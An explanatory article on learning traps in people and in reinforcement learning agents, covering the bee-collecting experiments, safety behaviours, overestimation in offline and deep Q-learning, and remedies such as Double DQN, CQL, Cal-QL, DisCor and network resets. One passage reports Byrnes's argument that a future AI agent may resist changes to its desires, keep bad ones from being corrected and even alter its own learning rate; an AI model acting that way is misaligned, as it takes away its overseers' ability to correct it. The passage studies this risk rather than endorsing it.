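In their task, people play beekeepers who decide whether to collect honey from cartoon bees. The bees differ in four features, such as pattern (stripes or spots) and number of legs (two or six), which makes 16 varieties. Only two of the features matter. For example, bees with both stripes and six legs might be dangerous and all others friendly. Collecting from a friendly bee earns 1 point, collecting from a dangerous bee loses 3, and avoiding a bee earns nothing. Four varieties are dangerous, so someone who follows the correct rule earns 12 points from each set of 16.

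Suppose a person gets stung by a striped bee and starts to look only at stripes. Half of the striped bees have six legs and half have two, but this person doesn't notice the difference. Striped bees seem to give 1 point half the time and take away 3 the other half, for an average of −1. Avoiding all striped bees is sensible given what the person is paying attention to.

From then on, the person approaches the 8 spotted varieties, earns 8 points instead of 12, and never gets stung. Every bee they approach turns out as expected, so every prediction error is zero. They could learn that legs matter only from striped bees, which they no longer approach. As the cookie learner showed, correction needs a representation that can distinguish the cases, and here the wrong value prevents the learner from acquiring one.

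Rich and Gureckis checked this reasoning in 2015 with a simulated learner that could shift its attention between features. When it received feedback only on the bees it approached, it kept avoiding some friendly ones. The problem disappeared in each of these variations:

- The learner received feedback on every bee.
- It could not shift its attention.
- It received as much feedback as before, but on randomly chosen bees.

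The random feedback shows that the error persisted because the learner's choices had left out the bees that could have corrected it, not because the learner had too little information. Shifting attention improved performance with full feedback, so it was not harmful in itself.

In the accompanying experiment, 101 people each saw 64 bees. Some received feedback only after approaching a bee, while others received full feedback. The people with limited feedback approached more bees in the first quarter of the game, which suggests that they valued information, but they chose correctly on 71.5 per cent of the final test trials, compared with 81.5 per cent for people with full feedback. Their choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely, so they were not just guessing more. They did not earn significantly less, partly because a few people with full feedback approached nearly every bee and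 were stung repeatedly.

The 2018 experiments found a robust trap. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than a quarter of the people who received feedback only after approaching learned the two-feature rule. *The limits of learning*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists two successful outcomes and one mixed outcome. In one of the successes, Ostrowski and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment and found a similar effect size.

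### Attempts to prevent the trap

Full feedback is the most reliable remedy, but outside the laboratory people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. An employer who rejects a job applicant does not see how well that person would have done the job. Rich and Gureckis looked for remedies that would work without full feedback. They made individual bees more distinctive, added chance to the outcomes, and hid some of the features. Some of these changes left the trap as common as before, and others made it harder to learn anything useful.

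The order of early experience also matters. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) controlled the first 24 bees people saw. One kind of safe bee had neither of the two risky features, and two other kinds had one each. In one order, people met dangerous bees several times before they saw one of the two kinds with a single risky feature. In another, they saw all three safe kinds before the first dangerous bee. The table shows which rules people were using at the end. Each condition had about 75 people.

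| Order of the first 24 bees | One-feature rule, full feedback | One-feature rule, feedback only after approach | Two-feature rule, feedback only after approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 21% | 48% |
| Danger before one safe kind | 8% | 43% | 40% |
| All safe kinds before danger | 4% | 29% | 54% |

When a single feature seemed to predict an early loss, twice as many people ended up in the trap. A model fitted to their choices suggested that their attention had narrowed. Starting with all the safe kinds left slightly more people in the trap than a random order did, but with groups of this size the difference could easily be chance.

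With a random order, the trap was also less common in the study by Liu and colleagues than in the study by Li and colleagues, where 39 per cent of a similar group fell into it. Liu and colleagues used three features instead of four, which may have made the two-feature rule easier to find.

Li and colleagues had more success when they reversed the payoffs, so that the four special varieties gave 3 points and the other twelve took away 1. Among people who got feedback only after approaching a bee, the odds of using the two-feature rule at the test were about eight times as high as with the original payoffs, though this estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 24). Li and colleagues think that frequent losses made people pay more attention to the bees.

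The difference between overestimates and underestimates offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the special bees have stripes and six legs, and someone looks only at stripes. With the payoffs reversed, half of the striped bees earn the person 3 points and half lose the person 1, for an average gain of 1, so the person approaches them all. The one-feature rule now makes people approach too many bees instead of too few, and the points they lose are evidence that the rule is incomplete. Reversing the payoffs made losses more frequent and also exposed the error, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of these helped.

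Children seem to do better than adults. Liquin and Gopnik's *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* reports three studies in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better. Exploring can lose points in such a task, so an adult who plays it safe may do well in the short run. That advantage disappears if a wrong rule lasts long enough or the world changes. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that people in the trap often fail to notice when the rewards change, and telling people to expect a change has not solved this.

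### Safety behaviours

People can also face what they fear many times without learning that it is harmless, if they take a precaution each time. Psychologists call such precautions safety behaviours. For example, someone who fears fainting in a supermarket may grip the trolley on every visit and believe that this is why they didn't faint.

Taking a precaution can prevent a fear from being extinguished. Suppose a person has learned that a cue leads to a shock and that pressing a button prevents it. If the cue then keeps appearing without shocks and the button is unavailable, the fear usually fades. But if the person can still press the button during this stage, they tend to go on fearing the cue after the button is removed.

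The temporal-difference rule predicts this difference. If the cue has a weight of −10 and the button press a weight of +10, the prediction is zero when they occur together. No shock comes, so the error is also zero, and the cue keeps its weight of −10 however often the person sees it with the button press. The same thing happened to the cookie learner when Joe and the learner only ever ate together. Without the button press, the prediction is −10, the error is +10, and the fear starts to decline.

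This matters for exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear to learn that it is safe. A therapist needs to find out what a patient does to feel protected and have them try the situation without it. Otherwise, the patient may conclude only that the precaution kept them safe.

But precautions do not necessarily ruin treatment. A patient who refuses to enter the supermarket learns nothing, so holding a trolley may be useful if it gets them inside and they later let go. The button had also prevented real shocks, whereas gripping a trolley may never have prevented anything. If the patient only half trusts a precaution, some prediction error would remain, and the fear could still decline slowly. Some fears persist even when people drop their precautions.

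### Avoiding an experience to keep one's desires

A person may also avoid something because they foresee that it would change what they want. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. Byrnes's everyday example is his refusal to try cigarettes. He may expect to enjoy a cigarette, but also expect the enjoyment to make him want more, until he has a strong desire that he would rather not have.

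Avoiding cigarettes for Byrnes's reason takes more than comparing two estimates, which is all the woman at the café had to do. The avoider has to predict how smoking would change their own future estimates, and then judge the result by their present ones. More information about the outcome would also affect the two people differently. If the woman learned what the restaurant served on the days she stayed away, she would soon go back, but a smoker's report that cigarettes are wonderful would only confirm the avoider's prediction.

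The motive can be hard for an observer to identify. Many people avoid cigarettes because they expect smoking to cause lung disease. They are making an ordinary prediction about an outcome, without considering whether smoking would change their desires.

Byrnes argues that agents with goals for the distant future will usually want to protect those goals. He imagines a man leading a disarmament project that will take years and may prevent a nuclear war. Someone offers the man a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because the drug would make him stop working on the project, which might then fail. The argument applies to almost any long-term goal.

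Byrnes considers this a strong default but not a certainty, because an agent may have other desires that favour change. People often welcome changes in what they want and describe themselves as older and wiser, although he admits that they may be making the best of something they can't prevent. He expects a future AI agent to have the same reason to resist such changes. Its designers might be glad if it protected good desires, but it could equally keep bad ones from being corrected. It might also protect its desires more directly than a person can, by changing its own learning rate.

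## Artificial agents that learn from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Engineers use it where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as in robotics and healthcare. People keep testing the options they overestimate and can return to those they have underestimated. An offline agent can do neither while it learns, so it gets no new evidence to correct either kind of error. The usual learning rule makes overestimates the greater danger.

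### Why the maximum favours overestimates

Many of these agents use a form of Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. Its prediction error is:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is the highest estimate for any action a′ available in the next situation. The rule uses it because a good agent would choose the best action there. But the highest estimate is often an overestimate.

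Suppose a menu has two dishes, each worth 6, and the agent's estimate for each is independently 5 or 7 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 6.5, because it is 7 unless both are 5, which happens a quarter of the time. With four dishes, the highest estimate averages almost 6.9. This overestimation is called maximisation bias, and bootstrapping passes it back to the earlier states and actions that led to the menu.

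Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that when m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. This is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

The errors need not come from chance. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered ten actions that were equally good in every situation. For each action, they fitted a curve to its exact values in a different set of situations. In almost every situation, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value. More flexible curves matched the known values better but overestimated more between them.

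One remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, each trained on different experience. One set picks the dish with the highest estimate, and the other supplies its value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the error that got a dish chosen does not affect the value it receives, and the average returns to 6. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted this idea to DQN, a neural network that learns to play Atari video games. In two games where DQN's overestimation was extreme, its scores fell when the overestimation began, while their version, Double DQN, was much more stable.

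Double DQN's second set of estimates is a delayed copy of the first, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, instead trained two value functions on separately drawn samples, using each one's estimates in the other's targets. Their method reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and outperformed it on 47 of 57 Atari games.

Two sets of estimates help less when both lack the same information. If nobody in the record ever ordered a dish, both estimates of its value have to come from similar dishes, and both may be too high.

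### Extrapolation error

Suppose an agent learns where to eat from a record of 100 lunches. Eighty were at the café and worth 5, and 20 were at the restaurant and worth 6 on average. A food stall that isn't in the record is worth 2, but the agent's network values it at 9 because it looks like places that did well elsewhere. An agent that could act would go there, get 2 and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't try the stall, so it keeps the estimate of 9 and also uses it as the target when estimating the value of every situation that leads to lunch.

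*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error. It can arise even for an action that appears in the record, if there are too few examples to show what usually follows it, or so few that errors in its estimated value hardly affect the network's training.

They tested a standard learning algorithm on a simulated one-legged robot, using three kinds of record:

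- A million steps from an agent that had acted with a lot of random noise, so that the record would cover many actions. The new agent's value estimates were still unstable, and it performed worse than the agent that had collected the data.
- The experience of an agent that was learning at the same time. Both agents trained on the same data, but the one that had not collected the data did much worse in every trial.
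- A million steps from an expert. The new agent soon started to take actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

An expert's record may seem ideal, but an expert rarely makes bad moves, so the record contains little evidence that they are bad.

### The tandem experiment

An agent can fail after training on the same data that taught another agent to succeed. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) investigated why in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two kittens received the same visual input, but only the kitten that controlled the movement producing it learned to see properly.

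In the tandem experiment, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its experience. A passive agent trains on the same batches of data in the same order. The two agents' networks differ only in their random starting weights. The passive agent plays only when the researchers test it, and it does not learn from those games.

The passive agent learned to play well only in the easiest games. The two agents' networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but differed more on other actions. After 100 million steps, they disagreed about the best action in more than 75 per cent of situations, on average across 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew with training. Both agents used Double DQN, so a delayed second set of estimates was not enough to prevent the overestimation.

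Ostrovski and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| Change | Gap between the agents |
|---|---|
| Passive agent uses the active agent's estimates as targets | Slightly smaller |
| Active agent takes more random actions | Substantially smaller |
| Passive agent draws on a larger store of past data | Somewhat smaller |
| Passive agent makes more updates on the same data | Larger |
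| Passive agent copies the active network's values for every action | Much smaller, and closed in some games |
| Passive agent trains only the last layer and shares the rest | Closed |
| 10–20% of the passive agent's data comes from its own play | Substantially smaller |
| 50% comes from its own play | Closed |

When the passive agent used the active agent's estimates as targets, it no longer overestimated values compared with the active agent, but it still played badly. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

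Another version gives stronger evidence for this. The researchers trained an agent until it played well, copied it, and trained the copy on games that the original continued to play without learning. Although the copy started with the same weights and the data matched its own behaviour, its play soon collapsed. This also happened when the copy learned only to predict the rewards that had followed each action, without a maximum or bootstrapping. Its predictions for the recorded actions became more accurate while its play got worse.

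Training on common actions probably interferes with the value estimates of rare ones, and the record contains too few examples of the rare actions to correct them. Overestimating one bad action is enough to make an agent start choosing it, which takes the agent into situations that the record covers even less well.

The agent's own games provide evidence about the actions it wrongly prefers. They also make the data more varied, which could help by itself. A larger store of the active agent's data also added variety but mostly delayed the decline, so the agent's own mistakes are probably especially informative. The researchers ran only a simple test of this and did not determine how much of its own data an agent needs, which they left to later work.

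### Staying close to the record

If an agent cannot check its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, it can avoid those actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning, developed by Fujimoto and colleagues, does this. A network trained to imitate the record generates several candidate actions, another network adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. The agent imitates the record if there is only one candidate and no adjustment, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning if the number of candidates and the size of the adjustments are unlimited.

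Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a world without randomness, a version of the method that uses a lookup table does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any situation in the record. The version that uses a neural network matched or beat the recorded behaviour in all their tests. In one test, the record came from an expert that chose 30 per cent of its actions at random and added noise to the rest, and the agent did much better than the recorded behaviour.

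### Penalising unfamiliar actions

An agent can also consider every action but lower its estimates where it has little data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the usual advice for agents that can explore, which is to raise uncertain estimates because trying an action will show whether it is good. An offline agent can't try the action, so it is safer to subtract a penalty that grows as the data get scarcer. The agent may then miss a good action that the record barely covers.

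Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, builds the penalty into training. The network looks for the values of Q that minimise:

λ (E_policy[Q(s, a)] − E_record[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_record[δ²]

E means an average, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the usual squared prediction error. The part in brackets lowers the values of actions that the agent's current policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the record. If an action is in both groups, the two effects partly cancel. The food stall is not in the record, so its value only falls, until the policy no longer favours it.

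In a lookup table, the estimate for each recorded lunch ends up as its average reward minus λ × (policy share ÷ record share − 1). Suppose λ is 1 and the policy currently chooses the café and the restaurant equally often. The café's estimate is 5 − (0.5/0.8 − 1) = 5.4, and the restaurant's is 6 − (0.5/0.2 − 1) = 4.5. The café's estimate is now too high, but the policy's average estimate is 4.9, below the true 5.5. Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty keeps the policy's average value from being overestimated, although the values of single actions may still be.

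The penalty has also wrongly ranked the café above the restaurant. The policy therefore shifts towards the café, which changes the penalties, until the agent chooses the restaurant 36 per cent of the time and both estimates are 5.2. This is better than the record, where the restaurant was chosen 20 per cent of the time, but worse than always choosing the restaurant, which the agent does when λ is 0.1. The weaker penalty works here because the recorded averages are accurate. An agent with only a few lunches to learn from could not assume that they were.

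### Never asking about unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), avoids the problem differently, by replacing the maximum over all actions with an estimate of the best value among the recorded ones. The calculation never uses the food stall's value, so the network's error in estimating it has no effect.

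The method fits a number V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions, weighting the squared error by τ where a Q-value is above V(s) and by 1 − τ where it is below. The result is called an expectile. At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average, which is 5.2 for the recorded lunches. It rises to 5.69 at τ = 0.9 and 5.96 at τ = 0.99, and approaches 6, the value of the best place in the record, as τ approaches 1.

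The order of the calculation matters because half the restaurant lunches were worth 12 and half were worth 0. If the agent took the 0.9 expectile of all 100 lunches, it would get 8.2, more than either place is worth, because this would give too much weight to the lunches worth 12. Implicit Q-learning therefore averages the outcomes of each action before comparing the actions.

To choose actions, the agent imitates the record but gives more weight to actions whose Q-value is above V(s). With a typical weighting, each restaurant lunch might count 20 times as much as each café lunch, and the agent would choose the restaurant 83 per cent of the time.

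The agent can also combine parts of different episodes. If one recorded robot went from A to B and another from B to C, the value of reaching C can pass back through B to A, and the agent can learn a route that no robot took. Kostrikov and colleagues found that this gave the agent an advantage in mazes over methods that only evaluate the recorded behaviour. But the agent cannot discover that an option nobody tried is better than those in the record.

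### What happens when the agent goes online

Many engineers use offline training as a head start and then let the agent learn from new experience. That experience can correct overestimates, but an agent trained with a penalty may instead underestimate values. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found that agents trained with conservative Q-learning often got worse when they began learning online, and then used much of their new experience to recover their initial performance.

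Suppose a strong penalty has left the agent with value estimates of 1 for the restaurant, 0 for the café and −1 for the stall. All three are too low, but their order is right. The agent tries the stall and learns that it is worth 2. Since 2 is higher than its estimate for the restaurant, it switches to the stall, even though the restaurant is really worth 6. It won't discover its mistake until it explores again.

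The evidence from Nakamoto and colleagues fits this explanation. When a simulated robot that picked up and placed objects began learning online, its value estimates jumped towards the true range, and its performance recovered over the same period. The timing alone does not prove that the low estimates caused the drop.

Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning, stops the penalty from lowering an estimate once it falls below the value of the recorded behaviour. In the bracketed part of the conservative objective, it replaces the policy's Q(s, a) with the larger of Q(s, a) and that value. The agent can calculate this floor from the rewards in the record without bootstrapping. In the lunch example, the floor is the average value of the recorded lunches, 5.2. The restaurant's estimate would stay at about 5.2 or above, so the agent would not switch to a stall worth 2.

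The floor does not prevent every bad switch. If the restaurant's estimate were 5.2, a new place worth 5.5 would still look better, even though the restaurant is actually worth 6. The floor also holds only approximately in a neural network. Still, in 2023, calibrated Q-learning beat the best existing methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

### Offline-to-online learning in 2025 and 2026

Newer work still finds the transition difficult. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) says that performance usually drops severely at first, and attributes this to the difference between the old and new data. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with calibrated Q-learning improved the agent in more cases than the other methods tested. With implicit Q-learning, an agent controlling the one-legged robot got much worse at first, but after a million steps of fine-tuning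 it was better than when it started. The main comparison allowed less than half that many steps, so a method's ranking may depend on how long fine-tuning lasts.

Calibrated Q-learning is still in use, for example in *FORCE* (2026), which applies it to the offline training of robots whose networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address excessive pessimism during the offline stage itself. They compute targets from several steps of recorded experience instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the returns of the recorded behaviour. They report better results than one-step methods on a standard benchmark. No method is best in all cases, so *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of algorithm as another setting to tune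 and uses some of the online experience to find out which pretrained agent will end up best.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the offline training to keep. Most methods continue to train on the old record after the agent goes online, partly to keep learning stable. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) reports that this is unnecessary if the agent begins online training with a short warm-up. Data from the warm-up adjust the old value estimates to the new conditions, and the agent can then discard the record.

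*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) discards the value estimates as well. It trains only the policy offline and starts a new critic, the part of the agent that estimates value, when the agent goes online. The new critic's estimates rose quickly, while those of a critic carried over from offline training stayed too low. The new critic also had smaller errors throughout fine-tuning.

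The old critic's estimates were low even though its training included no explicit penalty. The paper suggests that this was because the record contained many poor attempts, and bootstrapping spread their low returns back to earlier situations. The result shows that new experience can correct an old estimate so slowly that the agent would do better to start again, though it does not show that a warm-up would have failed to correct the old critic.

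## When experience does not correct a value network

An agent that can act has an advantage over one that learns from a fixed record, because it tries the actions it overrates. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) calls this the "self-correcting" property of Q-learning. If the agent's estimate for a bad action is too high, it takes that action often, gets poor results and lowers the estimate. The agent also sometimes acts at random, so it occasionally tests actions it underrates.

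This reasoning holds for an agent that stores its values in a lookup table and keeps trying every action in every state. Most modern agents store their values in a neural network, where an error can persist even when the agent has all the data needed to correct it.

### Wrong targets

In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) accept the textbook argument for bandits, which are problems that end after one choice and its reward. For example, an agent that overrates a food stall when choosing where to have lunch finds out by eating there. The paper calls this corrective feedback.

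In a longer problem, the agent compares its estimate with a target that includes another estimate. Suppose a street leads to the stall and the agent values both at 9, with no discounting. Walking down the street brings no reward, so the prediction error is 0 + 9 − 9 = 0. Repeated walks will not lower the street's value until a meal at the stall has lowered the stall's value.

To see how this affects learning, Kumar and colleagues trained a network on a simulated 16-by-16 grid. They gave it every possible step in the grid, so missing data could not explain a failure, and weighted the steps by how often the current policy would take them. In one run, the network trained on the true values, and its errors shrank in the places the policy visited most until learning was complete after about 25 rounds. In the other run, it trained on bootstrapped targets. For long periods, its errors tended to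 grow in the places the policy visited more, and the agent ended up performing poorly.

With bootstrapped targets on the same grid, the average error fell quickly at first and then settled well above zero, although the network was large enough to represent the right values. This happened less often when the network trained on a store of older experience, but on another grid the errors sometimes jumped after the policy had become almost perfect.

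### The seven-state tree

The correction can fail to start even though an agent that walks down the street will usually eat at the stall too. Kumar and colleagues explain why with a tree of seven states. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right to one of two middle states, then left or right again to one of four leaves. Its action at the leaf brings a reward and ends the episode.

If the agent turns left and right equally often, 100 episodes include 100 visits to the root, 50 to each middle state and 25 to each leaf. Only the leaves have actual rewards as targets, but each leaf gets fewer updates than the root or a middle state. The root gets the most updates, and its targets depend on estimates that may still be wrong.

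With a lookup table, this would only cause a delay. The leaf values would become accurate first, then the middle values, then the root's. But in this example the network treats some states as partly alike. Kumar and colleagues draw the states as circles and boxes, and updating the value of one circle also changes the values of the other circles.

Suppose the root and one leaf are both circles. Both are worth 0 and their estimates are correct, but an error in a middle state gives the root a target of 8. Each update to the root moves its estimate a quarter of the way to its target and moves the leaf's estimate half as far. The root gets four updates for every one the leaf gets. After four updates, the root's estimate is 5.5 and the leaf's is 2.7. The leaf's own update then lowers its estimate only to 2.1.

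The leaf's value was right to begin with, but it now gives the middle state above it a wrong target. In the cookie example, similar interference between V(me) and V(Joe) died out because both targets were actual rewards. Here the wrong estimates themselves become targets. In Kumar and colleagues' sequence, the values fail to converge. If training instead starts with the leaves and moves up the tree, the network learns the right values in a few rounds.

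### How the problem grows with depth

Kumar and colleagues also consider deeper trees, with H levels and about 2ᴴ states. One action at one leaf brings a reward of 1, and everything else brings 0. The network's features can represent the right values almost exactly, and every step in the tree is available for training. Even so, they prove that if Q-learning weights its data by how often the agent visits each state, it needs at least on the order of γ⁻ᴴ training rounds and may never converge.

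This number grows exponentially with depth, but slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, a tree with 20 levels has about a million states, but γ⁻ᴴ is only 1.2. It rises to about 150 at 500 levels and 23,000 at 1,000 levels, where the number of states has 302 digits. Kumar and colleagues give about a billion for 1,000 levels, but their figure also assumes that the agent takes every action at least 1 per cent of the time.

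The theorem therefore shows that good features and complete data do not guarantee fast correction. It gives little indication of how serious the problem is in a tree of ordinary size, and the experiments are better evidence on that question.

### Giving more weight to reliable targets

The remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose, DisCor, is to train more on steps whose targets are likely to be right. A second network estimates how much error has built up in each value:

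Δ(s, a) = |Q(s, a) − target| + γΔ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the agent would take in the next state. Each stored step then gets a weight proportional to:

exp(−γΔ(s′, a′) / τ)

The constant τ sets how strongly the method favours reliable targets. An action at a leaf ends the episode, so its target contains no estimate and its weight is 1. If the estimated error in the root's target is 10 after discounting and τ is 5, the root's weight is e⁻², or about 0.14, so the leaf's step counts about seven times as much. Once the leaves are accurate, the steps leading to them gain weight, and the correction spreads up the tree to the root.

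A more common method, prioritised experience replay, trains more often on steps with large prediction errors. That makes sense when the error comes from a surprising reward, as with the stale loaf. But a large error may also come from a wrong target, and then extra training makes the estimate worse. Prioritised replay did poorly in Kumar and colleagues' robot experiments.

DisCor can be added to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. When a simulated robot arm had to learn ten tasks at once, SAC with DisCor had about 1.5 times the success rate of ordinary SAC. After 500,000 steps, it had made progress on seven tasks, compared with three for ordinary SAC. DisCor also usually did better than DQN on three Atari games. On standard walking and running tasks, which SAC could already learn, the methods performed about equally well.

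These results are from 2020, with only three or four runs per experiment. DisCor's second network learns Δ by bootstrapping, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the first. In the grid experiments, a version of DisCor that used the true errors did somewhat better.

DisCor does not contradict the tandem experiment, in which a passive agent caught up with the active one when half of the passive agent's data came from its own play. This result shows that an agent's own experience is useful, but the active agent was an ordinary deep Q-learner, so matching it does not show that this experience removes every error.

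### Values that grow without limit

A wrong value can also grow with each update until it is far larger than any possible reward. This can happen when a learner combines bootstrapping, shared weights and off-policy data, which is data generated by a different policy from the one it is learning about. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

Two states and one weight are enough to show it. Suppose the bakery now bakes only for restaurants, so people who ask for bread at the counter get nothing. The true value of walking from the corner to the counter is 0, and so is the value of asking for bread there. The network's only feature is the smell of bread, which has a strength of 1 at the corner and 2 at the counter. With a weight of w, the two values are:

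V(corner) = w

V(counter) = 2w

Suppose w starts at 5, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. The walk from the corner brings no reward, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, and w rises to 5.4. This raises V(corner) by 0.4 but the target by 0.72, because the counter's value is 2w. The error therefore grows to 4.32, and every further update at the corner raises w by another 8 per cent.

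The smell at the counter has a strength of 2, so the estimated value there is 2w. Asking for bread brings a reward of 0 and ends the episode, so the prediction error δ is −2w. With a learning rate of 0.1, w changes by 0.1 × (−2w) × 2 = −0.4w, a fall of 40 per cent. The outcome depends on how often the data include this event.

| Updates at the counter | V(corner) after 100 updates at the corner |
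|---|---|
| After every corner update | 0.0 |
| After every 5 | 0.4 |
| After every 10 | 67 |
| Never | 11,000 |

An agent that walks from the corner to the counter and asks for bread updates its estimate at the counter once for every update at the corner, and its error soon disappears. If the agent learns instead from delivery drivers, who make the same walk but almost never ask for bread, it rarely corrects its estimate of the value of asking. It still uses that estimate to update the value at the corner, and the estimate grows without limit.

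Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth in this example. If the agent trains on the final outcome instead of an estimate, each update at the corner lowers w. If each place has its own weight, V(counter) stays at 10 and V(corner) settles at 9, so both estimates are wrong but do not keep growing. If the data come from the agent's own behaviour, the counter gets enough updates to pull the shared weight down.

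The combination does not always lead to divergence. If the smell were equally strong in both places, δ would be 0.9w − w = −0.1w, and the values would slowly shrink.

### Too much training on early experience

An agent can run into similar trouble if it trains too many times on data it has collected itself. Engineers often make the network update many times for each step the agent takes, because new experience can be hard to collect.

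*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a tendency to rely too much on early experience, which it calls primacy bias, a term from research on human learning. In an extreme test, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, trained on them 100,000 times and then continued as normal. It still performed badly after almost a million new steps.

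The agent might have failed because a bad start led it to collect poor data. To test this, they trained an agent with nine updates per step, which also performed badly. They then gave all its stored experience to an agent with a new network, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The experience was therefore good enough to learn from, but the old network could not learn from it. *Critic-Free Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that a new critic learned faster than one carried over from offline training.

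Nikishin and colleagues therefore tried resetting the network. At regular intervals, they replaced the weights in its last layers with new random ones and kept the stored experience. For SAC, which used a small network, they replaced all the weights. They also tested resetting on DrQ, which controls robots from camera images, and SPR, which plays Atari games. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results. The maximum score in the robot tasks is 1,000, but the Atari scores use a different scale.

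| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots | 569 | 762 |
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Performance dropped after each reset, but the agent usually recovered within a few thousand steps by training on its stored experience. When Nikishin and colleagues periodically deleted that experience, performance suffered badly. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and they more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. They brought no major benefit in a running task that the agent could already learn reliably.

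In one balancing task, the agent reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts, but its critic had converged on a useless solution and learned nothing from these successes. In another task, the value estimates diverged and did not return to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. With resets, the agent learned both tasks almost perfectly.

### Overfitting or divergence

Nikishin and colleagues describe primacy bias as overfitting, in which a network fits its early data so closely that it does badly on new data. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues question this explanation in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024). An overfitted network should at least give accurate values for the data it trained on, but when they repeated the experiment, the values for those data were far too high.

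A later experiment used an easier task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. The agent collected 1,000 random steps and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data. Its value estimates were reasonable at first but eventually became enormous, and more updates made them larger. Unlike in the earlier result, many agents recovered, though they needed a lot of new experience to bring the values down. Some did not recover after their values had fallen sharply from very high to very low. The two experiments used different tasks and amounts of data, which may be why recovery seemed impossible in one and only slow in the other.

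Hussing and colleagues suspected that the growth started with overestimates for actions missing from the data. To test this, they made the policy stay close to the recorded actions during the repeated updates. The values still grew, but much less. Their optimiser, Adam, which turns errors into changes in the weights, probably made the growth worse because it carries momentum from earlier updates into later ones. SAC already takes the lower of two value estimates to limit overestimation, but this did not prevent the growth.

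Their remedy is a one-line change to the critic. Before the last layer, the network divides its list of features by the length of that list:

f(x) = x / ‖x‖

The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared features. After this step, the feature vector always has length 1, so the earlier layers cannot inflate the value, and only the last layer's weights set its scale. In the bakery example, the smell would become 1 at both the corner and the counter, and the values would shrink instead of growing. The network could no longer tell the two places apart, but a network with many features can still distinguish states by the proportions between those features.

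With this change, the agent began to learn immediately after 100,000 early updates, and its value estimates were about the right size. On 15 simulated control tasks, the new critic performed about as well with 8 updates per step as the resetting method did with 32.

Hussing and colleagues also found that values diverged during ordinary training on a difficult running task with 32 updates per step. This happened at various times, not only near the beginning, so "primacy" may be a misleading name for at least part of the problem. The success of resets does not show whether overfitting or divergence is the cause, because new weights remove both an overfitted solution and an inflated one. The inflated values on familiar data are stronger evidence, and they point to divergence in the cases where Hussing and colleagues measured them.

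### Networks that stop learning

A network can also become worse at learning from new data after long training, even if it learned well at first. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

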